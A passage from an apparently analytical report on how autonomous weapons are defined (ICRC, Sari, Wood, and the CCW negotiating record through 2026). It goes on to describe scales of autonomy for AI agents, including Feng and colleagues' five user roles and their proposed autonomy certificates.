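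The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status probably won't change between activation and strike. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A weapon set to attack such vehicles could easily hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

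The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it to fire. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which it thinks probably include many that rely on machine learning.

The remaining weapons would face further limits on the number of strikes and on use near civilians. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon needs an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism. The ICRC adds that such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an army could feasibly use a different weapon that lets a person step in and spare civilians, the law may require it to.

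Read literally, these limits would also apply to anti-vehicle mines, since the ICRC says its proposed rules would add to existing weapons treaties, not replace them. A definition that includes mines could therefore reopen the argument over anti-vehicle mines that CCW members failed to settle. This may be one reason some governments prefer a narrower definition.

### Selection as a choice among candidates

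Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from the ordinary meaning of "select", which is to choose between alternatives. This requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some to others.

Sari finds the same idea in military practice. When NATO plans an attack in advance, its staff look for possible targets, build a file on each, check the quality of the intelligence, and then review whether an attack would be lawful. Commanders rank the remaining targets and approve some. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. Sari calls this whole narrowing process target selection, so the question about any weapon is how much of the narrowing people have left to it. He distinguishes three arrangements.

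| What people leave to the weapon | Sari's example | Does the weapon select? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole process, from finding candidates to approving one | None that he considers established | Yes, but not realistic at present |
| Striking a target that people have already picked | Missile that flies to fixed coordinates | No |
| Finding and striking members of a category that people have picked | Harpy | Yes |

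Sari argues that handing the whole process to a weapon is unrealistic because the weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence headquarters and access to the same information. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya used it in 2020 and described its capability as "fire, forget and find". Sari replies that even if the report is right, it does not show that the munition itself checked the intelligence or judged whether its targets were lawful.

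The Harpy is Sari's main example of a preselected category. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The munition then finds and attacks matching radars on its own, breaking off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari counts this as selection because the munition finds individual objects and confirms that they belong to the category. He considers it a modest form of selection because the radar's signal defines the category, so a match leaves little else to judge.

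Sari bases a more ambitious case on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. Its software learns in advance what a type of target looks like. In normal use, a pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, rank whatever it finds and divide its attack among them. The software would rely on visual features that only correlate with being a military vehicle, so a match would be weaker evidence than a hostile radar signal.

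On this reading, mines do not select targets. Sari discusses them alongside weapons fired at a preselected target, and says that mines typically apply no discriminating criteria, make no comparative choice and "merely react to environmental stimuli". He thinks people who liken a Harpy to a mine overlook crucial differences, since the victim sets off a mine, while a Harpy searches for targets that nobody knew about.

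Classing mines as weapons that do not select their targets creates a difficulty. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates does not select its target, because its crew has already done so. But the soldier who buries a mine does not select the lorry that sets it off. If the mine does not select the lorry either, nobody does, and the lorry is hit by chance. This position is consistent, but it removes the usual reassurance that when a weapon does not select its target, a person has.

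### Whether people can verify a target in advance

Sari also disagrees with the ICRC about the timing of legal judgments. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires those who plan or order an attack to check, as far as feasible, that its targets are military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military objects without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When a crew launches a Harpy, there is no particular radar to check yet, so the crew cannot finish verifying at activation, which is when the ICRC would have it do so.

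He breaks verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that it is the object about to be hit. With a Harpy, people make the legal decision for the whole category of targets before launch, and the munition does at least part of each of the other three tasks.

The same problem affects proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm excessive compared with its military advantage. Sari says nobody can make that comparison without knowing what the weapon will strike and what is next to it. An army could send the sensor data back to a person, but this would slow the attack. It could leave the judgment to software, but he thinks software is not yet capable of it. Or it could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects civilians nearby, but this would make the weapon much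 less useful.

Sari thinks this leaves the ICRC with a dilemma. If only people may make the legal judgments, and they cannot make them about an unknown target, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not claim that. Otherwise, the ICRC must accept that a machine may perform part of the legal assessment, which it denies.

The ICRC's paper suggests a partial reply: machines may carry out technical tasks, provided that people have judged whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful. Suppose a commander knows that only enemy warships can fit the profile in a certain stretch of sea. She has then arguably verified any ship that fits it, even though she cannot say which ship it will be. Sari would object that it is unclear where the technical task ends and the legal one begins, because matching an object to the profile is itself part of verifying it.

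The dispute matters little in practice where the profile is reliable and civilians are absent, but a great deal near a busy road, as the example of the thousand lorries suggests. Mines are the harder case for Sari. If verification is unfinished until someone or something has identified the particular object, nobody can finish it for a buried mine, because the soldier has gone and a spring can check only weight. The ICRC's rule at least applies to someone who can still act on it, the soldier laying the mine.

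### The American definition

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

In a submission to the United Nations, the United States explained that both definitions concern the function that people rely on the weapon to perform. They do not depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, because technical criteria could soon become obsolete. So a mine is not excluded just because its mechanism is as simple as a spring. But the submission does not settle whether a soldier who lays a mine relies on it to select a target or only to explode.

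According to Sari, the 2025 American working paper *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that the talks in Geneva have not focused on land mines and booby-traps, for which *Amended Protocol II* "already provides a sound legal framework". This is a reason not to regulate mines twice. It would apply equally if mines did select their targets, so it does not support Sari's claim that they merely react.

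The ICRC could accept most of the American point and draw the opposite lesson. If limits on time and place, together with fencing and monitoring, are a sound way to deal with weapons that nobody controls at the moment of the strike, they are an obvious starting point for other such weapons. The ICRC calls the existing treaty limits "indicative baselines" for rules on autonomous weapons, but adds that new rules would have to reflect how those weapons work.

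### Wood's objection to broad definitions

Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, objects in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that opponents of autonomous weapons define them too broadly. He adopts the usual "select and engage" definition himself and notes that it covers many weapons, including homing torpedoes, anti-radiation missiles and the missile-defence guns that most navies have used for decades.

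He argues that the objection does not apply to many of the weapons the definition covers. Critics say that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but most autonomous weapons in use or under development attack ships, aircraft, tanks or missiles, and many of them never need to make that distinction. An argument about armed robots in a city street therefore has little bearing on a gun that shoots down missiles at sea.

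Wood does not discuss mines, and they fit his argument badly. An anti-personnel mine is one of the simplest weapons, yet civilians often set it off. If the definition includes mines, the critics' objection is plainly correct for at least one weapon it covers.

Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, urged governments to keep the definition broad so that the rules would address the dangers of growing autonomy. A broad definition doesn't require banning everything it covers. The ICRC, for example, proposes prohibiting weapons aimed at people but only restricting most weapons aimed at objects. Wood's objection is strongest against those who move directly from a broad definition to a blanket ban.

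Wood also denies that a weapon can attack anyone. In his view it only executes a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory after a crew fires it. The ICRC would agree that a human always makes the decision to attack. Wood and the ICRC differ over what that human is responsible for, as one of Wood's examples shows.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers, and assumes it is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law permits the drone and forbids the bomb, because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

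Wood's conclusion depends on treating the command centre as the target, which makes the cleaners' deaths incidental harm, as they would be with the bomb. For the ICRC, each person the drone selects and shoots is the object of a separate attack, and the user expects some of these attacks to be directed at civilians. So the meaning of "select" can determine whether a dead cleaner is legally collateral damage or the victim of an unlawful attack. Wood is right that fewer people would die, but his comparison with the bomb leaves out that the drone aims at people one at a time.

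### A counter, a torpedo and a shell

The pressure mine and the Harpy are easy to tell apart. Devices that lie between them put more strain on both readings.

Suppose an army buries a mine under a road and sets it to explode under the fifth vehicle that passes, hoping to hit the middle of a convoy. The ICRC's paper does not discuss such a mine, but its reasons apply equally. The soldier who lays the mine still does not know which vehicle will be fifth, and the counter does nothing to protect a bus. The counter may even add to the danger, because villagers who have watched four lorries pass may believe that the road is safe.

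The counter is a difficult case for Sari's reading. The mine lets four candidates pass and destroys the fifth, which resembles a choice among alternatives, but its rule depends only on the order in which the vehicles arrive. A defender of Sari could say that the counter just postpones the mine's reaction until the fifth stimulus. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a device can pass over some candidates in favour of another without selecting, and that selection would require criteria about what the candidate is.

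Suppose a navy anchors a container holding a torpedo to the seabed. A microphone picks up passing vessels, and a computer compares their sound with stored recordings of enemy submarines. If a vessel's sound matches, the container releases the torpedo, which homes in on the submarine. Sailors would call this a mine, and it waits like one. But it also uses a library of signatures, as a Harpy does, and lets merchant ships pass.

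Sari's two tests lead to different conclusions about the torpedo mine. It matches individual vessels to a category, which he considers genuine selection in a Harpy. But it also stays in place until a submarine comes by, which is his reason for saying that a mine does not select. The contrast between waiting and searching is less sharp than it sounds, because a Harpy's seeker also waits for a radar to transmit. Its search is active because the Harpy flies around. If matching is the better test, as Sari's own explanation of the Harpy suggests, the torpedo mine selects its target, regardless of what sailors call it.

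The ICRC would count this device as autonomous but relatively easy to use lawfully. The organization says a merchant ship is less likely to set off a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine. The American reason for setting land mines aside would not apply to this device, since *Amended Protocol II* deals with mines used on land.

The third device, the sensor-fused munition, already exists. The ICRC counts it as autonomous, but under the American directive its classification may depend on what the crew knows. The air controller near Kirkuk who called in sensor-fused bombs against forces on a known ridge had arguably selected a specific group of targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. A crew that fired the same munitions into a valley because tanks might be there would have selected only a category of target.

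Sari accepts that such cases blend into each other. Some homing weapons lock on to a target after launch. If users widen the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, he says, the weapon "shades into" the arrangement he illustrates with the Harpy. The same type of munition can therefore fall on either side of his line, depending on how its crew uses it. The ICRC could reply that even the controller near Kirkuk did not know which vehicles the bombs would hit, or whether a civilian car had just driven into the area.

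### Matching and comparing

"Selecting" can refer to two operations, and separating them clarifies much of the disagreement. One is matching, a yes-or-no test on a single object, and the other is comparing, which means ranking several objects and taking the best one.

A pressure mine matches, because its spring responds only to loads above a threshold. Sari's statement that mines typically apply no discriminating criteria is therefore too strong. A mine that detonates under a lorry but not under a pedestrian discriminates by weight, however crudely, and the German PARM mine discriminates a little more.

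Neither comparing possible targets nor matching an object to a category distinguishes a Harpy from mines of this kind. The mines do not compare targets, but a Harpy does not always need to either. Sari says that a weapon of the Harpy's type may have to rank several radars, depending on the system and the situation. He counts it as selecting its target because it matches individual objects to a category. If selection required comparison, a Harpy would select its target when two radars were transmitting but not when only one was. If matching is enough, a pressure mine selects its target too.

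The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group on these weapons, lists identifying, selecting and engaging a target separately. In his proposal for the treaty talks, Sari prefers a broad notion of selection that includes identification. He also reports that "identify" in the talks mainly means matching sensor data against a stored profile. Together, these points bring a mine's yes-or-no test closer to selection than he allows.

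A stricter view separates detecting a target from selecting one. Sari reports that the United Kingdom made this distinction in 2018. It suggested that Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles on its own, can detect a target from parameters that people have set but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On this view the difference is one of kind, and mines clearly do not select their targets. But neither does the Harpy, and probably neither does any other weapon discussed so far, so a definition this strict would exclude the weapons that made governments want a definition.

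Sari's best remaining argument is that a Harpy searches. A mine can harm only those who come to it, and people can avoid a minefield if they know where it is. A searching weapon can reach people and objects that would otherwise have been left alone. This gives armies a good reason to treat the two weapons differently, but it concerns where the weapon may strike more than who picks the victim. Lasting longer can also partly make up for not moving, since a mine that lies under a road for years may encounter more vehicles than a munition that flies for a few hours.

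When a weapon strikes the first thing that matches, the victim depends on the order of arrival, which neither the user nor the machine has chosen. This is true of a pressure mine, a Harpy that finds one radar at a time, and presumably a BONUS munition as its sensors sweep the ground. These weapons differ in how good the match is and how much the user knows about what might turn up. Both are matters of degree, and they seem to account for most of the danger to civilians. The ICRC's reading captures that danger better, but its definition is so wide that we learn little from it about a particular weapon until we add the limits on that weapon's use.

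Comparing is a different kind of step from matching, because a system that compares passes over something that would have qualified. Sari's imagined SPICE-250 does this when it ranks the vehicles it has found. The refund agent in the online shop does both, since it matches a customer's message to the owner's instruction and then has to pick one of two lamps. A rule that assigned a higher autonomy level to agents that "select" would have to specify which of these two steps counts as selecting.

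## How governments worded the test for autonomous weapons, 2019 to 2026

In September 2026, governments agreed on a text that uses the word "select" without ever having agreed on what it means. They negotiated it in Geneva in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which the treaty's parties set up in 2016. All 128 parties may attend, and 80 to 100 governments usually do, including the major military powers, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former member of the American delegation. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence.

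Until 2023 the group negotiated a new report each year and lost much of its unfinished work. The parties then gave it three years to work on a single draft, the "rolling text", under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The draft opens with a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapon systems, in effect a provisional definition.

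Three example launches help show what each change of wording did. In the first, a crew fires a radar-homing missile at one air-defence radar whose position it knows. In the second, a gun crew fires sensor-fused shells at a convoy it has spotted, and the munitions inside them pick out the vehicles. In the third, a crew sends a Harpy into an area to attack any radar of a given type. Every wording since 2019, read literally, covers the Harpy's mission, so the changes mostly affected the missile and the shells.

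### From "or" to "and"

In 2019 the group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was among the essential characteristics of these weapons. Sari, who traces the drafting in detail, draws attention to the "or". If the phrase is a test, a weapon passes it with only one autonomous function. The test would cover the missile, which steers itself into the radar, and probably many ordinary guided weapons. In 2025 delegations that wanted to require all the functions cited the 2019 passage in support, although its "or" suggests that one is enough.

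The rolling text of August 2024 joined the three functions (identify, select and engage) with "and", but it also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". That phrase might have included software that only suggests targets to a commander, and the November 2024 revision dropped it. The revision also changed the verbs to "identify and/or select, and engage". To meet the revised test, a weapon had to engage its target autonomously and perform at least one of the other two functions.

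That made the meaning of "identify" important, and Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's records. The word can mean detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a stored profile, building that profile before launch, or judging that the target is lawful. The missile identifies a target in the sense of confirming that it has found its radar, but not in the sense of checking unknown objects against a profile, as the shells' munitions do with the vehicles below them.

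Sari thinks the "and/or" added little. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he argues that if people make every selection decision and the weapon only identifies and engages, it is attacking a target they have already picked.

In May 2025 the Chair shortened the phrase to "select and engage", explaining that "select" already included identification. Many delegations welcomed the change because they thought it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the boundary between the weapons under discussion and other weapons. On an ordinary reading, the shorter phrase would not cover the missile, because its crew has already selected the target. The shells are harder to classify, since the crew chooses the convoy but leaves the shells to select vehicles within it.

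The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify", reversing its position from 2015 to 2018, when it had mostly treated identification as part of selection. Under its proposed definition, a system identifies when it "scans an environment for potential targets and matches a person or object" against a profile that people have set. This fits a Harpy well but a pressure mine poorly, because the mine's spring does not scan anything. By December the definition was gone, but "identify" remained.

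The draft of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Requiring three functions gives governments more room to argue that a weapon lacks one. People compile a Harpy's library of radar signals before it takes off, so a government might claim that people do the identifying and that the munition only selects and engages. Subparagraph A blocks this argument because it includes systems even if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

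Subparagraph B deals with the word "lethal", which comes from the group's mandate. A system counts even if someone can use it merely to damage objects or cause injury. Otherwise a government could have argued that a Harpy is not lethal because it attacks radars. Subparagraph C allows later changes, including the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

### The exclusion clause

At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that subparagraph A might extend the draft to fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies can use lawfully. The crew of a homing missile also sets the parameters of a target. A sentence added to the draft on 5 March excludes systems whose users choose the specific target or targets.

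By 5 June the sentence also covered groups of targets. Under it, a system does not count as an autonomous weapon when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system". This excludes the missile and apparently the shells too, because the crew has determined the group, even though the munitions choose among its members. The wording is close to the American directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

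Sari considers this clause more useful than the verbs. People always do part of the identifying and selecting beforehand, for instance by building the target profile, so he thinks a list of functions cannot separate the human's work from the machine's, but asking who determined the specific target can. In August he advised the group to return to "select and engage" and keep the exclusion.

The results below come from reading each wording literally, and no government has endorsed them.

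| Wording | Missile at a known radar | Shells at an identified convoy | Harpy at any radar of a type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "identification, selection or engagement" (2019) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "identify and/or select, and engage" (November 2024) | Depends on "identify" | Covered | Covered |
| "select and engage" (May 2025) | Probably not covered | Depends on "select" | Covered |
| "identify, select, and engage" (December 2025) | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
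| The same verbs with the exclusion clause (June 2026) | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

### The position of one word

In July the characterization became paragraph 25 of the group's draft final report. The Chair later suggested adding a word so that the exclusion would apply to a "specific group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript, shows delegations arguing in the final week about where to put the word.

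The sentence excludes some weapons, so narrower wording leaves more weapons covered. Bangladesh feared that "specific group of targets" could allow a system to find individual targets within a broad category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean that people had determined each target in the group. The ICRC had suggested this word order, and Panama and Colombia supported it. South Korea thought "specific" was redundant there, while Spain thought the Chair's version added nothing but was willing to accept it.

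The order of the words affects whether the shells count as autonomous. A crew that sees a column of vehicles on a road has determined a group, but it may not have looked at every vehicle. If the sixth vehicle is an ambulance that joined at the last crossroads, the shells might count as autonomous under the ICRC's wording, because nobody had determined that the ambulance was a target.

Ireland raised the problem that the user's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. If shells arrive a minute after the crew has spotted a convoy, the same vehicles will probably still be there. If a loitering munition arrives three hours later, half the lorries may have left and a bus may have joined the rest. Brazil had proposed an addition to deal with this, which Panama described as referring to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Ireland,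 Panama and Nigeria supported it, and Germany was interested but still studying it.

South Korea also suggested mentioning lethal force in the opening sentence, to accommodate governments that wanted lethality stated more clearly. New Zealand warned that this could make the characterization too narrow or conflict with subparagraph B. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair circulated a revised report but asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone for now because he was still thinking about it.

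### What the Chair put on record

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair put text on a screen and read out the understandings the group had worked from. The United Nations transcript of this meeting is also machine-generated and garbled in one place, but its main points are clear.

The Chair said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterization, and that the test is therefore what a system is able to do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The June draft used "can", which means much the same. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

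The negotiators of the Mine Ban Convention faced a similar choice in 1997, when they dropped "primarily designed" so that states could not exempt a dual-purpose mine by relabeling it. The same reasoning applies to Mini Harpy, which has both an autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. A government cannot take it out of paragraph 25 by describing it as mainly operator-controlled. However, the Chair did not say whether a weapon still meets the capability test if its maker disables the autonomous mode in software but a later update could restore it.

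He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning, ordering or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category does not qualify, so the exclusion does not apply if the system itself works out which objects within a class to identify, select and engage. This explanation largely met Bangladesh's concern without moving the word.

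The Chair's explanation is not part of the paragraph, so a government could later prefer another reading. But no delegation challenged the explanation at that meeting, which gives it some weight.

The group then adopted the report by consensus. The Chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, but *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports that governments agreed on Saturday. The session may have run past midnight, since the Chair had proposed to "stop the clock". UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Chair's statement is a better guide to the meaning of paragraph 25 than the June draft, which lacked both "is capable of" and the extra "specific".

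### Three launches under the September understandings

The missile fired at one known radar is the simplest case. Its crew has determined the specific target, so the exclusion applies even though the missile guides itself for the last part of its flight.

A Harpy sent against the same radar is a harder case, because it may attack another radar of the same type if the intended one stays silent and the other starts transmitting. The crew meant to hit one radar but did not restrict the munition to it. "Determine" presumably has to mean more than "hope to hit", or the exclusion would cover almost any launch.

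The convoy closely matches the Chair's example of a formation, so the paragraph does not cover the shells, even though the munitions' sensors still determine which vehicles they hit. The Chair did not say how long the crew's identification of a convoy remains good enough, so his statement does not answer Ireland's concern.

A Harpy sent to attack any radar of a type in an area falls within the paragraph, because its users have chosen a class and the munition finds the members. If intelligence officers know that exactly three such radars are in the area, a crew that has identified those three and launches Harpies against them has arguably determined a specific group. The crew has not done so if it launches the same munitions against "radars of this type". The flights could be identical in both cases, so the classification would depend on what the crew knew and decided beforehand.

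This happens because the opening sentence of paragraph 25 is about what a weapon can do, but the exclusion is about what people did before a particular attack. The same Harpy could therefore fall outside the characterization in one attack and inside it in another.

The negotiators wrote the exclusion for weapons, but it is easy to apply to the refund agent. An owner who tells the agent to refund one particular order has determined the specific target, while an owner who tells it to settle any valid complaint up to 50 euros has described a class of targets and left the agent to find them.

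### Mines and the missing trigger

Mines seem to stay outside paragraph 25 because of a shared assumption rather than its wording. Sari reports that delegations widely regard mines and booby-traps as outside the characterization because *Amended Protocol II* already governs them. The United States has argued that "it makes sense not to include them". The December draft does not name mines, but its subparagraph C would let governments exclude them later.

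The exclusion clause does not settle whether mines fall under the definition. A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine has not determined a specific vehicle or a specific group of vehicles. The mine responds to anything heavy enough, which looks more like a class. On a literal reading, then, mines are excluded only if they do not identify or select their targets, and Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether they do.

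None of the wordings from 2019 to June 2026 mentions what triggers the strike. The mine treaties depend heavily on the trigger, but the governments discussing autonomous weapons concentrated on the target and who determined it. For the final session, the ICRC proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The phrase comes almost word for word from the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

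### The ICRC's support and Turkey's reservations

In the same paper, the ICRC supported the July draft of paragraph 25, calling its characterization "workable and principled" and urging governments not to weaken or narrow it. The paper came out in August, before the negotiators made their last changes, so the endorsement does not automatically extend to the September wording. The adopted exclusion also puts the word "specific" where the ICRC had not wanted it.

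The ICRC thought the July text as a whole was strong enough to be a basis for negotiating a treaty, but not to serve as the treaty itself. Besides the ban on weapons that target people, it wanted to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An earlier draft had contained such a restriction.

Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, joined the consensus but read out a long list of reservations just after the Chair's statement. It regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and as leaving future understandings open. It also understands the report to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

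Turkey's other reservations concern the report's legal effect. Turkey interpreted every "must" in the text as restating duties that a state already has. That interpretation matters because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to verify targets. Turkey also said that references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

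These reservations limit what the consensus proves. Governments agreed on how to describe an autonomous weapon, but at least one did so on the understanding that the description creates no new obligations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its report, the group asked the CCW's Review Conference, due in November, to endorse the agreed elements and decide how the group should continue. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, governments explained what they wanted next. Their positions are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-generated transcript.

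Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Austria said the September outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that important paragraphs were missing and that some governments had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It saw no point in another round of discussion, because the earlier rounds had not resolved the remaining disagreements. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama wanted negotiations on a new protocol and suggested that if the group continued as before, it should meet for no more than five days.

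Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. India asked for more time to deliberate and for a place to compare how states apply the agreed elements. It also warned against stigmatising new technology.

The United States praised the characterization as flexible and clear. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and specialised subgroups, but not a treaty. France was ready to negotiate an instrument but would accept a weaker mandate if that was what everyone could agree on. China and the United Kingdom stressed consensus and did not say what form the result should take.

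The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise: governments agreed on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward because governments could now begin drafting. Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing. The news service swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed.

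The ministry is right that the task has changed, since the group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements. But the new mandate postpones the question that divided governments most, and they must still settle it by consensus. Supporters of a treaty have another route, because Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Just Security had said even before the September session that such a majority probably existed. Nearly 100 of the 128 parties would be more than enough, though they could not oblige the United States or any other military power to join the protocol.

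## How autonomy levels for AI agents are defined now

Researchers who grade AI agents have mostly started by asking how much a person still has to do, whereas the governments in Geneva settled on asking who determined the specific target. Some researchers rank an agent by the human's role while it works, and others by the range of tasks it can perform alone. Both kinds of scale usually run from 0 or 1 to 5, so they look alike even though they measure different things.

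### From undersea equipment to chatbots

Autonomy levels are older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model with types of automation as well as levels, according to the literature review in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The best-known scale today covers driving automation and comes from the engineering body SAE International. It runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car never needs a driver.

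Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, proposed six levels of autonomy for AI in general. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 a person fully controls the task and uses AI as a tool for small parts of it, such as checking grammar. At level 2 the AI is a consultant that does a substantial part of the work, but only when a person invokes it, for instance to summarise documents. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads while a person guides it or does some of the subtasks. At level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent, which they considered not yet possible at the time.

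On their account, greater ability makes the higher levels possible but not necessarily right, since a teacher may want pupils to work without AI however good it is. They also cite Shneiderman's observation that high automation can coexist with high human control, which is hard to reconcile with any single scale on which one rises as the other falls.

### Five roles for the user

Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's, so "consultant" refers to the AI on the first scale and the user on the second. Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request, the research task on generative AI described earlier.

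At L1 the user is an operator. For example, she decides to read reports first and look at data later, and the agent helps her in the browser and then the code editor by suggesting search terms, summarising a page on request and completing lines of code. It acts only when she invokes it or approves its suggestion.

At L2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, she handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and the agent does the reading. The agent can now work on its tasks while she works on hers. She can rewrite anything it produces or take over at any moment.

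At L3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads for longer periods and asks her which strands of the literature to pursue or whether its sources are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but she may no longer be able to edit its work or take control directly.

At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent no longer asks for her expertise. It contacts her when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, and she can specify beforehand which actions need her approval. In Feng and colleagues' example, an L3 agent might ask what she wants from the final report, while an L4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

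At L5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off switch but cannot give the agent any other input. If the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way round. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may exceed the benefits in most cases. They think an L5 agent might be justified if it works in a sealed environment, or if a user's interventions would demonstrably make the result worse.

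| Level | User's role | Controls the developer has to provide | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Planning by the user, invocation or approval before actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Transfer of control in both directions, shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
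| L4 | Approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

The boundaries between levels depend on different criteria. L2 and L3 differ mainly in whether the user can take over, while L3 and L4 differ mainly in what the agent asks the user about. An agent that hardly ever asks, but whose work the user can freely edit, is at L2 by the first criterion and L4 by the second. The framework has no rule for which criterion takes priority.

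### Certificates and how to test for a level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An independent body would issue them. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. If the developer later added a tool, such as one that can change a database, the certificate would need renewal.

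Other developers could consult the certificate before combining agents. In a team of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer. Feng and colleagues also think the certificate could be useful in companies' safety frameworks, which often set thresholds by what a model can do alone. If an L4 agent can earn money only after a user gives a simple approval, its risk is similar to that of an L5 agent that needs no approval.

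The proposed method for finding an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate T, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals and refusals, as an L4 user would, then adds advice as an L3 user would, and so on. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it reaches T.

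This test fits their definition badly because it depends on the agent's success, not on the designers' intentions. A poorly built agent might run unattended, never consult anyone and fail most of its tasks. It would miss T in the first round and get a low level or none, and a certificate based on that result would understate how independently the agent acts.

### Grading by the range of tasks

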